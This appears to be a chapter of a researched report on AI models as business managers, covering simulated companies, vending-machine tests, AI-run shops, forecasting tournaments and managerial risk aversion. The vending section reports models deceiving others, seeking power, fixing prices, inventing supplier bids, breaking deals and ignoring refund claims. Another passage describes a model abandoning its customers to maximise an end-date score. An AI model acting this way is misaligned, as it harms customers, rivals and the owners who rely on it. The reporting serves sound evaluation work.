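Only a developer, or a researcher with an open model, can make the last change in the table. A firm can test the others on its own decisions by rewriting the briefing and running each version several times. If stating the goal is enough to change the advice, the firm has an easy remedy and doesn't need to know which kind of training produced the default.

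## Can models run a company over months or years?

The best models of 2026 can run a simulated company at a profit for 500 days, but most models lose money, and many go bankrupt. Long simulations have a stated goal, usually to finish with as much cash as possible, so the lack of a goal can't explain why a model neglects new business. Some failures come from caution, and others from overspending, losing track of the plan, or having no reserve when the market worsens.

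Unlike in the battery simulation, an agent here makes decisions every week or month and has to find out for itself what customers want. Early mistakes also reduce the money available for later decisions.

### A start-up with a million dollars

In CEO-Bench, a test from Princeton University, an agent runs an invented company that sells software subscriptions. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes the set-up. The company starts with $1m and no customers, and the agent sets prices, advertising, research and support, and negotiates with large clients. The score is the cash left after 500 days. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

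Customers fall into 26 groups with different budgets and standards, and the agent can't see how satisfied any of them are. It has to infer this from cancellations and complaints, or pay for market research. Spending reduces the balance at once, while revenue arrives on billing dates and research takes days or weeks.

When the agent improves the product for everyone, rivals copy part of the improvement and customers come to expect more. Improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on these targeted improvements. Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three of its runs, spent 11%.

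The Decoder reported the first scores, in which Fable 5's best run reached $47.15m, Claude Opus 4.8's $27.8m and GPT-5.5's $21.3m. The Princeton researchers replaced these results in July 2026, and GPT-5.5's best run now ends with $33,000. A change that large is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures. The table gives the revised results for ten of the 16 models and for a simple rule without AI.

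| Manager | Bankrupt runs, out of 3 | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Not reported | $15.8m |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6m |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3m |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4m |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | $71,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $44,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | Bankrupt by day 160 |
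| Grok 4.20 | 3 | Bankrupt by day 59 |

Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The three models that made money in their best runs each went bankrupt at least once. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but even the best of their runs lost 63% of the starting capital.

Which record is better depends on whether the owner can spread the risk. If GPT-5.6 Sol's two bankruptcies count as zero, its three runs averaged about $3.8m, while Qwen's average was at most $365,000. An investor who could back many such companies would choose Sol, but someone with all their savings in one company might not, although Qwen would have lost most of those savings too. Three runs are far too few to estimate the odds of bankruptcy.

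The fixed rule beat every model, but the comparison favours the rule. The researchers tried 24 versions of it on the same simulated economy as the models and kept the best one. The rule also advertised on the most effective channel for its customers from the start, while the models had to discover that channel. The result still shows that a simple plan could work. The winning version kept its prices fixed, served a single customer group, and spent about $7,000 a day on development and advertising. At that rate, the starting capital would last less than five months without revenue. The rate was the highest of the three the researchers tried, so investing heavily and early was worthwhile in this market.

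The test's scoring can also encourage models to neglect a company's long-term future. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers faster than the other leading models, then let their number fall to zero by day 420. Most real owners would be dismayed to end up with $11.3m in cash and no customers, but the test counts only the cash on day 500, so keeping customers beyond that date does not raise the score.

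### Eight companies in one market

In the Princeton test, rivals follow preset rules. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses models to run the rivals too. Eight companies, each starting with $500,000 in cash, sold competing products to the same customers for 500 days. Every week, the models set prices, stock levels and budgets for marketing, research and service, and could bid for large orders. They could see public prices but not each other's accounts.

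The score was a company's final cash plus the sale value of its remaining stock, minus what the company was worth at the start, so a negative score means the company lost value. The researchers ran the market 27 times. In each of three simulated economies, they ran it once with all eight models and eight more times with a fixed rule replacing one model at a time. Each model ran 24 companies in total, as did the fixed rule.

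| Manager | Average score | Bankruptcies, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $117,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,000 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,000 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | −$47,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | 9 |

Avoiding bankruptcy is weak evidence of good management. Only 16 of the 216 companies went bankrupt, but 145 lost value. Four of the models never went bankrupt, and neither did the fixed rule, which came fourth. One of those models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, lost more than twice as much as the rule on average.

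The two best models succeeded in different ways. GPT-6 Astra kept cutting surplus stock and unused capacity. GPT-5.6 Sol spent more on marketing and capacity, sold more, and then shrank the company as demand weakened. Qwen wrote down in advance what would make it reverse a price change or budget decision. Yan and colleagues suggest that the successful models kept their spending in line with actual demand. This is a hypothesis drawn from the models' notes and accounts, but it fits both Astra's careful management and Sol's expansion.

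A company's results also depended on its rivals. When Sol replaced the rule, Claude Sonnet 5's company did about $196,000 worse on average, and Sonnet spent more on development and innovation in all three economies. This was one of only four effects, out of 56 pairings, that were fairly stable from run to run. A company that matches a strong rival's investment but can't win those customers only adds to its costs, though the choice may look bold. Astra's rivals did about $50,000 better on average than they did against the rule. Yan and colleagues found that these rivals lost revenue but cut their spending by more.

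Investing little is probably less of a disadvantage in this market than in the Princeton one, because the companies here lost money as a group in every economy tested with all eight models competing. A model that invests little could rank near the bottom in the Princeton simulation and respectably in this one, with the same attitude to risk in both.

### Growth without a reserve

In an older experiment, a model failed because it was too aggressive. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that 344 people played a simulation of the American car industry from February to July 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o played it too. Players tried to raise their company's market value and avoid being dismissed by a virtual board for as long as possible.

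According to heise online's *AI as boss*, researchers used a business simulation to compare GPT-4o with the best two players from each of two groups, students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. The model did better on almost every measure, including product design and cost control. But after its early success, it concentrated on short-term growth and profit. When demand in the simulation then collapsed, much as it did during the coronavirus pandemic, the board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than the students. The best students had expanded more carefully and could adapt.

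The bank managers also chased short-term growth and lost their jobs sooner than the students, so this mistake was not unique to AI. The experiment tested only one model, now very old, and one of the paper's authors founded the company that designed the game. Still, a more cautious strategy would have served the firm better in this case.

### Waiting until the cash runs out

A manager can also fail to prepare for a downturn by doing nothing. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, made models the finance chief of an invented lending company for 132 months. In their test, called EnterpriseArena, the company starts with $15m. Each month, the model can make up to 20 enquiries, such as checking the cash balance or asking for a forecast, and then take one action:

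- close the books, which produces accurate accounts;
- ask investors or lenders for money;
- pass, and let the month go by.

A model has to start fundraising early because a request may fail, and a successful one brings in 70% to 100% of the sum requested after a delay of one to six months. Lenders agree more readily than investors, but the company must repay loans with interest. A model that closes the books this month can't raise money until next month. If the cash balance falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

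Across eleven models, only 16% of runs lasted the full 132 months. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned from good to bad. GPT-5.4 took no action in 99% of months and ran out of cash after 43 months on average. It analyzed the company's position at the start and never updated that analysis. Qwen3.5-397B repeatedly requested forecasts and market reports but never closed the books, and it put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone. The most successful model was the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which survived in 80% of runs. It closed the books in 28% of months and requested funding throughout.

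Two finance professionals, with at least eight and 14 years of experience, both survived the same simulation. They closed the books in 94% of months, rarely asked for money, and built up more than $150m in cash during the first 20 months, before the downturn.

The experts were more cautious than GPT-5.4, even though its passivity might look like a low-risk bias. Raising money in good times is like buying insurance, because the company pays interest or gives up shares now in return for protection later, so a risk-averse finance chief should be especially keen to do it. Passing every month left the company exposed, although nothing seemed wrong for a while. Llama-3.3-70B raised no money, and its cash balance still climbed to a peak of about $39m before falling below zero after 38 months on average.

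The experts' high score is less impressive as a business result because the scoring formula rewards raising outside money more than building a profitable lender. It adds five times the last year's revenue to the remaining cash and subtracts a small charge for each enquiry, but it doesn't subtract outstanding loans or the new investors' share of the company. The experts raised $207m on average and finished with $137m in cash, about 90% of their score. The test is good evidence that these models failed to prepare for a downturn, but much weaker evidence about how well anyone ran the business.

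Some of the passivity may come from the software around the model. In both 500-day tests, the software clears the conversation every simulated week and keeps only the model's own notes, so the model loses any plan it didn't write down. The Decoder also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 acted far less often, and did worse, when they ran the start-up through popular coding assistants. The Princeton researchers suspect the cause was those assistants' built-in instructions, which were written for software development. A firm that found its agent too passive would have to check the surrounding software before blaming the model.

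### Vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has given models much smaller businesses to run, both simulated and real. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year. The agent must negotiate with suppliers who may try to cheat it, and handle late deliveries and refund requests. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000.

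In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into an average of just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 performed worse than earlier models but, unlike Opus 4.6 and 4.7, did not deceive others or seek power to win. It still joined price cartels, though less often.

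The most recent results come from a version in which several models compete. Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same competition, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Fable 5 went further in some other simulations. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes price-fixing in nine of 12 runs and a plan to make a competitor dependent on its supplies.

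An adviser that generally disliked risk would be unlikely to recommend any of this. Real managers can go to prison for price-fixing, and a firm that cheats its customers may lose them. But the simulation doesn't deduct fines or legal costs from the bank balance, and the instruction in the competition was simply to make more money than the other models. The models may have been indifferent to legal risk, or they may have assumed the game had none. Either way, a firm faces a similar danger, because an agent could avoid risky investments and still take serious legal risks.

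### Real shops

Real shops test whether simulation results hold when suppliers and customers are people. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions, quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) explains that the shop lost money because small mistakes added up and customers talked the model into discounts. The shop did better in a second phase, but Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed the model, its instructions, its tools and its division of roles all at once, so nobody can tell which change helped.

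By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, while people did physical work such as restocking. Futurism reported that one agent with $1,000 to spend ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined its business.

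In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to whole shops, opening Andon Market in San Francisco and giving an agent $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how the agent handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that it hired staff successfully but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. The agent predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. An early account from the Retail Owners Institute put total revenue at only $2,000. In that account, Axel Backlund, one of the founders, said the agent could do each task separately but that "a strategic element" might be missing.

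An agent also runs a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm. Willison reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) that the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and bought 22.5kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It did better at recruitment. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers without help.

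People still made the most strategic decisions about Andon Market: to open a shop, to put it in that city, and to sign a three-year lease. They also limited the damage a mistake could do. Andon Labs employs the shop's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay even if the agent has a bad month.

The real shops suggest that agents buy too much, but reporters are more likely to write about a shelf of useless canned tomatoes than about an agent that never tried a promising new product. These accounts can therefore show that overspending happens, but not that it is more common than excessive caution.

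### How much of this is caution?

The clearest case of a low-risk bias is Claude Opus 4.7 in the Princeton test. Even in its best run, the model repeatedly recommended in its notes spending less, waiting and protecting cash. The company survived that run but lost 93% of its capital. The test set an explicit goal, so a missing goal can't explain the caution, but the choice of goal may have contributed. When a model has to maximise its cash balance, any investment lowers that balance until it pays off. In Fable 5's best run, the balance fell from $1m to about $626,000 in the first 30 days before growing to $12.6m.

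For *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai and colleagues built another test, CEO-Bench, which is shorter than the others and tests one decision at a time. A model reads the conflicting views of four executives, responsible for finance, technology, operations and marketing, and decides how much capital to move between business units. A program then scores the plan on how well it balances the advice, whether the shift is suitably bold, whether it takes account of past decisions, and whether it stays within the company's constraints.

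Five models produced 65 plans, one for each of 13 scenarios per model. The most common fault was too small a shift, which the program found in 21 plans. Thirteen plans put money in the wrong units, ten were inconsistent with earlier decisions, and only five broke the constraints. In these small or older models, the pattern does look like caution.

The size of a shift can be misleading, as two of the scenarios show. In one, a company with about eight months of cash and heavy debts has a unit in a fast-growing market. The marketing chief wants to move 20% to 25% of the capital, while the finance chief warns of trouble with lenders. The two best plans moved 12% and 14%. Qwen-Plus and Nemotron moved 7% and 6%, which the program rated as too timid. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21%, following the marketing chief and ignoring the limits the others had described.

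In the other scenario, the company has been investing in a growth unit for several rounds when the unit's market suddenly shrinks by 35%. Qwen-Plus moved 22% of the capital out of the unit and received the highest score. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3%, on the grounds that the unit still had long-term potential. The test labels this plan "conservative" because it changed little. But the plan kept money in a risky business with a shrinking market, and Haiku favoured the growth unit in both scenarios, which is the opposite of what a low-risk bias would produce.

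The average scores in Dai and colleagues' study don't support their conclusion that models which engage more deeply with conflicting views act less decisively. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma, the two models that weighed the advice best, also scored highest on suitable boldness. Each model handled the executives' views and the final decision in a single pass, so no adviser could argue back as a real finance chief would.

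The long simulations support a low-risk bias in particular models, but not in language models generally. Opus 4.7 held its cash, while GPT-4o grew without a reserve and GPT-5.4 stopped managing. In the Princeton test, Anthropic's larger models became less cautious with each release. Opus 4.8, released after Opus 4.7, explored widely at first and turned passive once it had built up some cash. Fable 5, released later still, kept revising its strategy almost to the end. This pattern covers only three models from one developer, but it runs against the trend Allen and McDonald found in 2025, when several of the newest models were the ones that neglected the new technology.

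## Do models judge business prospects better than managers?

In late 2025, the best models were more accurate than managers and investors at predicting which of 30 real crowdfunding projects would raise the most money. This is evidence of strategic foresight, the ability to predict uncertain business outcomes, which can't be tested on simulated companies. But managers who consult a model don't reliably forecast better, and accurate forecasts don't guarantee good investment decisions.

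### Thirty projects with unknown results

A model can "predict" a product's success from memory if its training data included the outcome. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde avoided this problem by using 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds proposed products. All 30 projects launched after every model's training data ended. The researchers collected the forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money, and archived them publicly before anyone knew the results.

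GPT-5 condensed each project's page into about 500 words, leaving out the product's name, the money raised so far and the public's comments. Nineteen models then compared the 30 projects two at a time. Each model judged all 435 pairs in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. In each comparison, the model wrote a short analysis and picked the project it expected to raise more money. The number of comparisons a project won determined its place in that model's ranking.

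The researchers also recruited 346 American managers online. Each manager judged three pairs of projects, and the researchers combined all the choices into one ranking. Three investors ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without software. They were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme, with experience in fields such as banking and venture capital.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
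|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Less than 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

### What a correlation of 0.74 means

The rank correlation measures how far each project's predicted place was from its actual one. If d is that distance and n is the number of projects, then

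ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0. With 30 projects, a score of 0.74 means a typical error of about six places, compared with about nine for the best investor and about twelve for a random ranking. Of the 435 possible pairs of projects, Gemini ordered about 344 correctly and the best investor about 291. Random guessing would get about 218 right.

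Comparing the best of 19 models with the best of three investors favours the models, because the top score in a larger group is more likely to owe something to luck. But the average model scored 0.51, which also beats the best investor. The gap between Gemini and that investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063), since the sample had only 30 projects. The researchers repeated the test on 26 later projects with models only. Gemini's score fell to 0.63, while GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting scored 0.69.

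The human competition was also fairly weak. The managers earned $7.50 for about 15 minutes' work, plus a small chance of a bonus, and no veteran venture capitalist took part. In Smelser's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (2026), Csaszar points out that business foresight has no recognised champion to beat like Garry Kasparov in chess.

The managers look better in the last column of the table, which shows how much of the money raised by the true top five went to the five projects that a forecaster ranked highest. Two projects, a finger ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of that money, so the score mostly depends on ranking both in the top five. The managers' combined ranking was poor overall but captured 85%, about as much as the better models, so it would have worked well for someone looking only for a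 few big successes.

### How far a simple rule gets

The models may have benefited from the obvious fact that people on crowdfunding sites pay for objects more readily than for apps. Of the 30 projects the paper lists, 13 were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. Always picking the physical product gives the right answer for 192 of the 221 pairs that contain one of each. Combined with guessing on the other 214 pairs, this orders about 69% of all pairs correctly, slightly more than the best investor did.

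This rule was found by looking at the results, which gives it an unfair advantage, but it also gets about 67% of the pairs right among the 26 later projects. Gemini's rankings clearly drew on more than the rule. If Gemini matched the rule on the mixed pairs, it must have ordered about 71% of the others correctly. Still, it beat the one-line rule by only ten percentage points, compared with 23 for the managers. In the Princeton start-up simulation, a fixed rule beat every model. A firm testing a model's forecasts should therefore compare them with a rule of thumb as well as with its own staff's forecasts.

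### When combining judgements helps

Combining forecasts hardly helped in the tournament, although it often improves accuracy because different people's errors partly cancel out. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67, and a combination of the three best models scored about 0.69. Only Gemini combined with GPT-5 Mini did better than Gemini alone, at 0.77, and that gain is too small to distinguish from luck.

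Asking the same model repeatedly didn't help much either. If n answers have a correlation of r with one another, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers. At a correlation of 0.9, ten answers are worth about 1.1, because the model makes much the same mistakes each time.

An earlier study, *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict this. It had older AI models compare business models in pairs and found that combining many judgements brought the rankings closer to those of human experts. The study first used 60 business models written by AI, then 60 from a competition.

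Single judgements by the models were often unreliable in *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, a study from the Harvard Business School AI Institute. When the researchers swapped the order of two businesses, GPT-4 Turbo picked the same one 80.9% of the time at best, and GPT-3.5 did so only 29.9% of the time in one test. Choosing at random would give the same answer half the time, so GPT-3.5 was mostly choosing by order in that test.

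The combined ranking pooled judgements from several developers' models, using different prompts and assumed roles such as founder or investor. By the measure used in the tournament, its correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.46 for the AI-written businesses and 0.72 for the competition entries. It picked the experts' favourite in five of ten industries in the first part and four of ten in the second. With about six businesses per industry, guessing would pick the favourite in one or two of the ten. Adding more judgements helped more than varying the models, roles and prompts.

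The two studies are compatible because each ranking in the tournament combined 870 judgements, with pairs shown in both orders, which removes much of the noise and position bias that Doshi and colleagues found. A manager who asks a model once which of two proposals is better gets neither benefit. Unlike the tournament, Doshi and colleagues measured agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and the weakest investor in the tournament did little better than chance.

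Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde call the poor results of adding a person an "augmentation trap". That conclusion applies to averaging rankings that a person and a model made separately from the same 500-word summaries. Managers deciding about their own company usually know things that a briefing leaves out, such as which engineer is about to leave, but people in the tournament had no chance to use such knowledge.

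### A board of chatbots

Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, compared discussions instead of forecasts. The researchers, from INSEAD and the Wharton School, gave the same business case to six boards of executives and to one board made up of AI agents. Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, describes a two-hour meeting on a set agenda. Human experts and AI assessors then scored each board on eight criteria:

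- the quality of its decisions;
- how easily a company could carry them out;
- collective learning;
- directors' participation;
- use of facts;
- fairness of the process;
- depth of the discussion;
- the chair's performance.

The AI board did better than the executives on almost everything. According to the assessors, the executives "hesitated and circled around options" and made little use of the documents they had received. The AI board quoted figures from the documents and reached clear decisions with next steps. It was weaker on the informal and personal parts of a board's work.

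None of the eight criteria measures whether a decision would have made money. A clear plan can still be wrong, and in the ambiguity experiment Gemini's recommendations looked just as ready to use when it had guessed at missing facts. The board experiment had only one AI board, so its results can't show how much such boards vary. AI assessors may also favour text that resembles their own.

The executives had less reason to prepare for a case study than for a meeting about a company they are responsible for, but busy directors skim their papers before real meetings too. The experiment's most useful finding may be that a model reads all the papers.

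### Can models foresee something new?

Many strategy scholars would say that none of this is strategy. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that models predict from past data, while strategy depends on a causal theory of something that doesn't exist yet. They use the term "data–belief asymmetry" for a gap between what someone believes and what the available data support. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight.

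Before 1903, attempts at powered flight had failed, and anyone forecasting from that record would have predicted another failure. The Wright brothers had a theory of what the earlier machines lacked, above all a way for the pilot to control them. They used it to choose their experiments, and their gliders and wind tunnel produced new data. Similarly, a firm with an unproven product has no sales figures to learn from, but if it has a theory of why customers would switch, it can test that theory on a few of them.

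The tournament weakens one part of this objection. The models predicted the products' results well above chance, even though the products were new and their results unknown. So learning from past text doesn't prevent a model from judging a new product, at least when buyers' tastes resemble past tastes. That condition probably held on Kickstarter, where favoring physical products was enough to beat the best investor. It would not hold for a product that changes what customers want.

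The tournament provides little evidence on the other part of the objection, which concerns where the theory comes from. The founders had already thought of the products and explained why people would want them, so the models only had to judge those explanations. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde accept that predicting from past patterns may work better on Kickstarter than in a new industry.

Felin and Holweg's broader claim, that AI can't produce new knowledge, is too strong, given that models produced original mathematics in 2026. But a theory about customers is harder to check than a proof, because a firm usually has to spend money to test it. To answer the objection fully, a researcher would have to let models invent ventures and choose the first experiments, then track the results in a real market.

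### Do managers forecast better with a model's help?

Most managers will use a model as an adviser, so its accuracy matters less than how they use its advice. Consulting ChatGPT made forecasts worse in an experiment that *Harvard Business Review* published in 2025. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users ended up more optimistic, more overconfident and less accurate.

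The experiment used one company and one month, so a sudden rise in Nvidia's shares could have made the optimists look skilled. But models do seem to have a tendency that would cause this error. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that models' forecasts were too optimistic and relied too heavily on recent performance, although short-term gains tend to reverse. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Green, adds that models make these mistakes despite having learned the research on them, and that better prompts reduce the problem only modestly.

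Nvidia's price had risen sharply before the experiment, so a model that extrapolated the trend would have encouraged optimism. The experiment didn't test this explanation. If it is right, these models may favour whatever has done well recently, such as a fast-rising share or a firm's profitable old product. They would not be generally pessimistic about risky investments.

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) tested whether a chatbot helps managers choose between two start-ups. In the study, 348 people with experience of strategic decisions watched two Kickstarter videos, one for a water-filter bottle that later succeeded and one for a power-socket accessory that failed. Some participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot, and some had only three minutes to assess each start-up.

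| | Chose the successful start-up without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Time limit | 54% | 65% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small. With a time limit, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about four percentage points to a gain of about 25, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from the chatbot. It also used only one pair of start-ups, so it can't show that the chatbot helps in general.

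Without a time limit, people who used the chatbot considered more than twice as many kinds of strategic factor, such as costs and competition, as those who didn't. They also felt more overloaded, felt less ownership of their analysis and remembered fewer of the points they had come up with themselves. People who had both the chatbot and a time limit felt the most rushed.

GPT-4o had instructions to list weighted pros and cons using only the videos, whereas in the tournament a model picked a winner. A longer list of considerations may not help a manager who doesn't know which ones matter, and the experiment does not show whether people would have chosen better after seeing a good model's forecast.

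People also respond differently to the same AI recommendation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* describes a study in which 140 senior American executives decided whether to invest in a new technology after reading that an AI system had recommended it. Some committed up to 18% more money than others, depending on how they usually made decisions.

The article sorts the executives into three types. Sceptics ignored the recommendation because they wanted to understand the analysis themselves. Interactors weighed it against their own view. Delegators largely let the AI decide, which could protect them from blame if the investment failed. The article warns that delegators may take unjustified risks, but a cautious recommendation would protect them from blame equally well. A manager who already wants to postpone a difficult investment could cite the AI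 as the reason.

The executives only read that a system existed and never used one, and the article cites nothing published after January 2021. It also doesn't report a comparison group that received no recommendation, so part of the 18% may reflect differences unrelated to AI.

The design of the tool can change these habits. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) studied AI advisers built for strategy. According to Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde's summary, whether people examined the advice critically or accepted it passively depended on whether they used a structured assistant or a general chatbot.

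### Why a good ranking doesn't settle an investment

A ranking shows which option is best, but not whether any of them is worth the money. Suppose five proposals cost $5m each, and a model ranks them correctly. If the best one brings in $4m on average, a risk-neutral firm with no other aim should reject all five. If the ranking is the same but even the worst brings in $6m on average, the firm should fund as many as it can afford.

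To decide on a single project, the firm needs to know the chance of success and how much it could gain or lose. A model could correctly rank the $10m successor product above every alternative without knowing whether its chance of success is 25%, which is below the break-even point of one in three, or 50%, which is above it. The tournament tested only whether the models could pick the project that would raise more, not whether they could estimate such a chance.

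The test also couldn't show whether models prefer low-risk choices. A model lost nothing if it picked a project that was unlikely to succeed and the project failed, and it had to choose one project from every pair. A firm has to decide how much to spend on a project, what to cut to pay for it and when to stop, and unlike the forecasters, it can influence the result.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were among the best forecasters in the tournament, yet both had done worse than the average student at running the battery company. The two skills also related differently to general ability. In the tournament, models that did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, also made better forecasts. But among the newest models in the battery simulation, those with higher science scores tended to do worse. A firm that let GPT-5 divide its research budget because it forecast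 well would have been relying on a skill that the tournament didn't measure.

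## When is a low-risk choice a mistake for a firm?

Turning down a risky project is usually a mistake if the project would make money on average and the firm could easily survive its failure. Large companies with many shareholders and many separate projects are often in that position. Turning the project down may be the right choice if one failure would close the firm, if the firm's projects would all fail together, or if the firm could learn a lot by waiting. An AI model that gives every firm the same cautious advice will be wrong for some of them.

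### Pooling and spreading risk

Suppose a company can invest in a project with an even chance of gaining $2m or losing $1m. The expected value is a gain of $0.5m, but the risk of a loss is enough to put many managers off.

Now suppose the company has ten such projects, and the success of one has no effect on the others. The expected gain is $5m. If k projects succeed, the total result in millions of dollars is

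2k − (10 − k) = 3k − 10,

so the company loses money overall only if three or fewer succeed. That happens in 176 of the 1,024 equally likely combinations of success and failure, or about 17% of the time. With 23 projects, the chance falls below 5%.

Pooling makes an overall loss less likely but makes the worst case bigger. Ten projects can lose $10m between them, though the chance of that is only 1 in 1,024. The argument therefore holds only if the company can pay for a bad run.

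Shareholders can spread risk further by owning many companies. Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, describe a project with an even chance of raising profits by $11m or reducing them by $10m. Someone who owns one ten-thousandth of the shares stands to lose $1,000, probably from a portfolio that includes many other companies. A manager who rejects the project for fear of losing $10m is protecting these shareholders from a risk they would barely notice. The argument is weaker for a family with all its wealth in one business, and it leaves out employees, who can't spread their risk over several jobs.

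Some mistakes can be identified without knowing how much risk the owners will accept. In another of Rabin and Bazerman's examples, a manager has two meetings in one morning. In the first, the manager gives up a certain profit of $70m for an even chance of $64m or $78m. In the second, the manager rejects a $6m investment that has an even chance of returning $16m or nothing. The table compares the total profit from these two decisions with the total from the opposite choices.

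| Decisions | Bad luck | Good luck |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the first gamble, refuse the second | $64m | $78m |
| Refuse the first gamble, accept the second | $64m | $80m |

The opposite choices would have done at least as well in every outcome, so the manager gave up money without reducing the risk. A firm that used an AI model for many decisions could make the same mistake, because several models become more cautious as the sums grow, and some change their answer when the question is reworded.

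### Human managers are not a neutral standard

Managers also turn down projects that would be good for the company when refusing makes sense for them personally. In Outlook Business' *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly* (2017), the Nobel-winning economist Richard Thaler recalls offering each executive in a class from a publishing company a project with an even chance of gaining $2m or losing $1m. Only three of the 22 would take it, while their chief executive wanted all of them to. One explained that success might bring a pat on the back and a small bonus, but failure could mean dismissal.

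The story is an anecdote whose details vary. Enterprise Garage's *The “narrow framing” and “dumb principal” problem in corporate innovation*, which retells the version in Thaler's book *Misbehaving*, has 23 executives. A larger survey, Coface's *Risk Management* (2026), is consistent with the story. Half of its 1,250 senior decision-makers agreed that saying "no" is safer than finding a structured "yes", and only 52% said that their leaders back teams when managed risks don't pay off. Coface sells credit insurance, so it benefits if firms say yes and buy protection. The survey also asked about feelings rather than actions, so CPA Practice Advisor's *57% of U.S. Finance and Risk Executives Default to ‘No’ on Growth* (2026) goes further than the question when it reports that these executives "would rather turn an opportunity down".

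Besides fearing dismissal, people can avoid a risk because they overestimate it. Rabin and Bazerman describe an experiment in which Benartzi and Thaler offered students a series of 150 small gambles with real money, with an average total gain of $6 and a 1 in 300 chance of an overall loss. Only 49% accepted, and on average the students put the chance of a loss at one in four. When the researchers showed them a picture of the possible results, 90% accepted. Most of those who had refused had apparently misjudged the risk.

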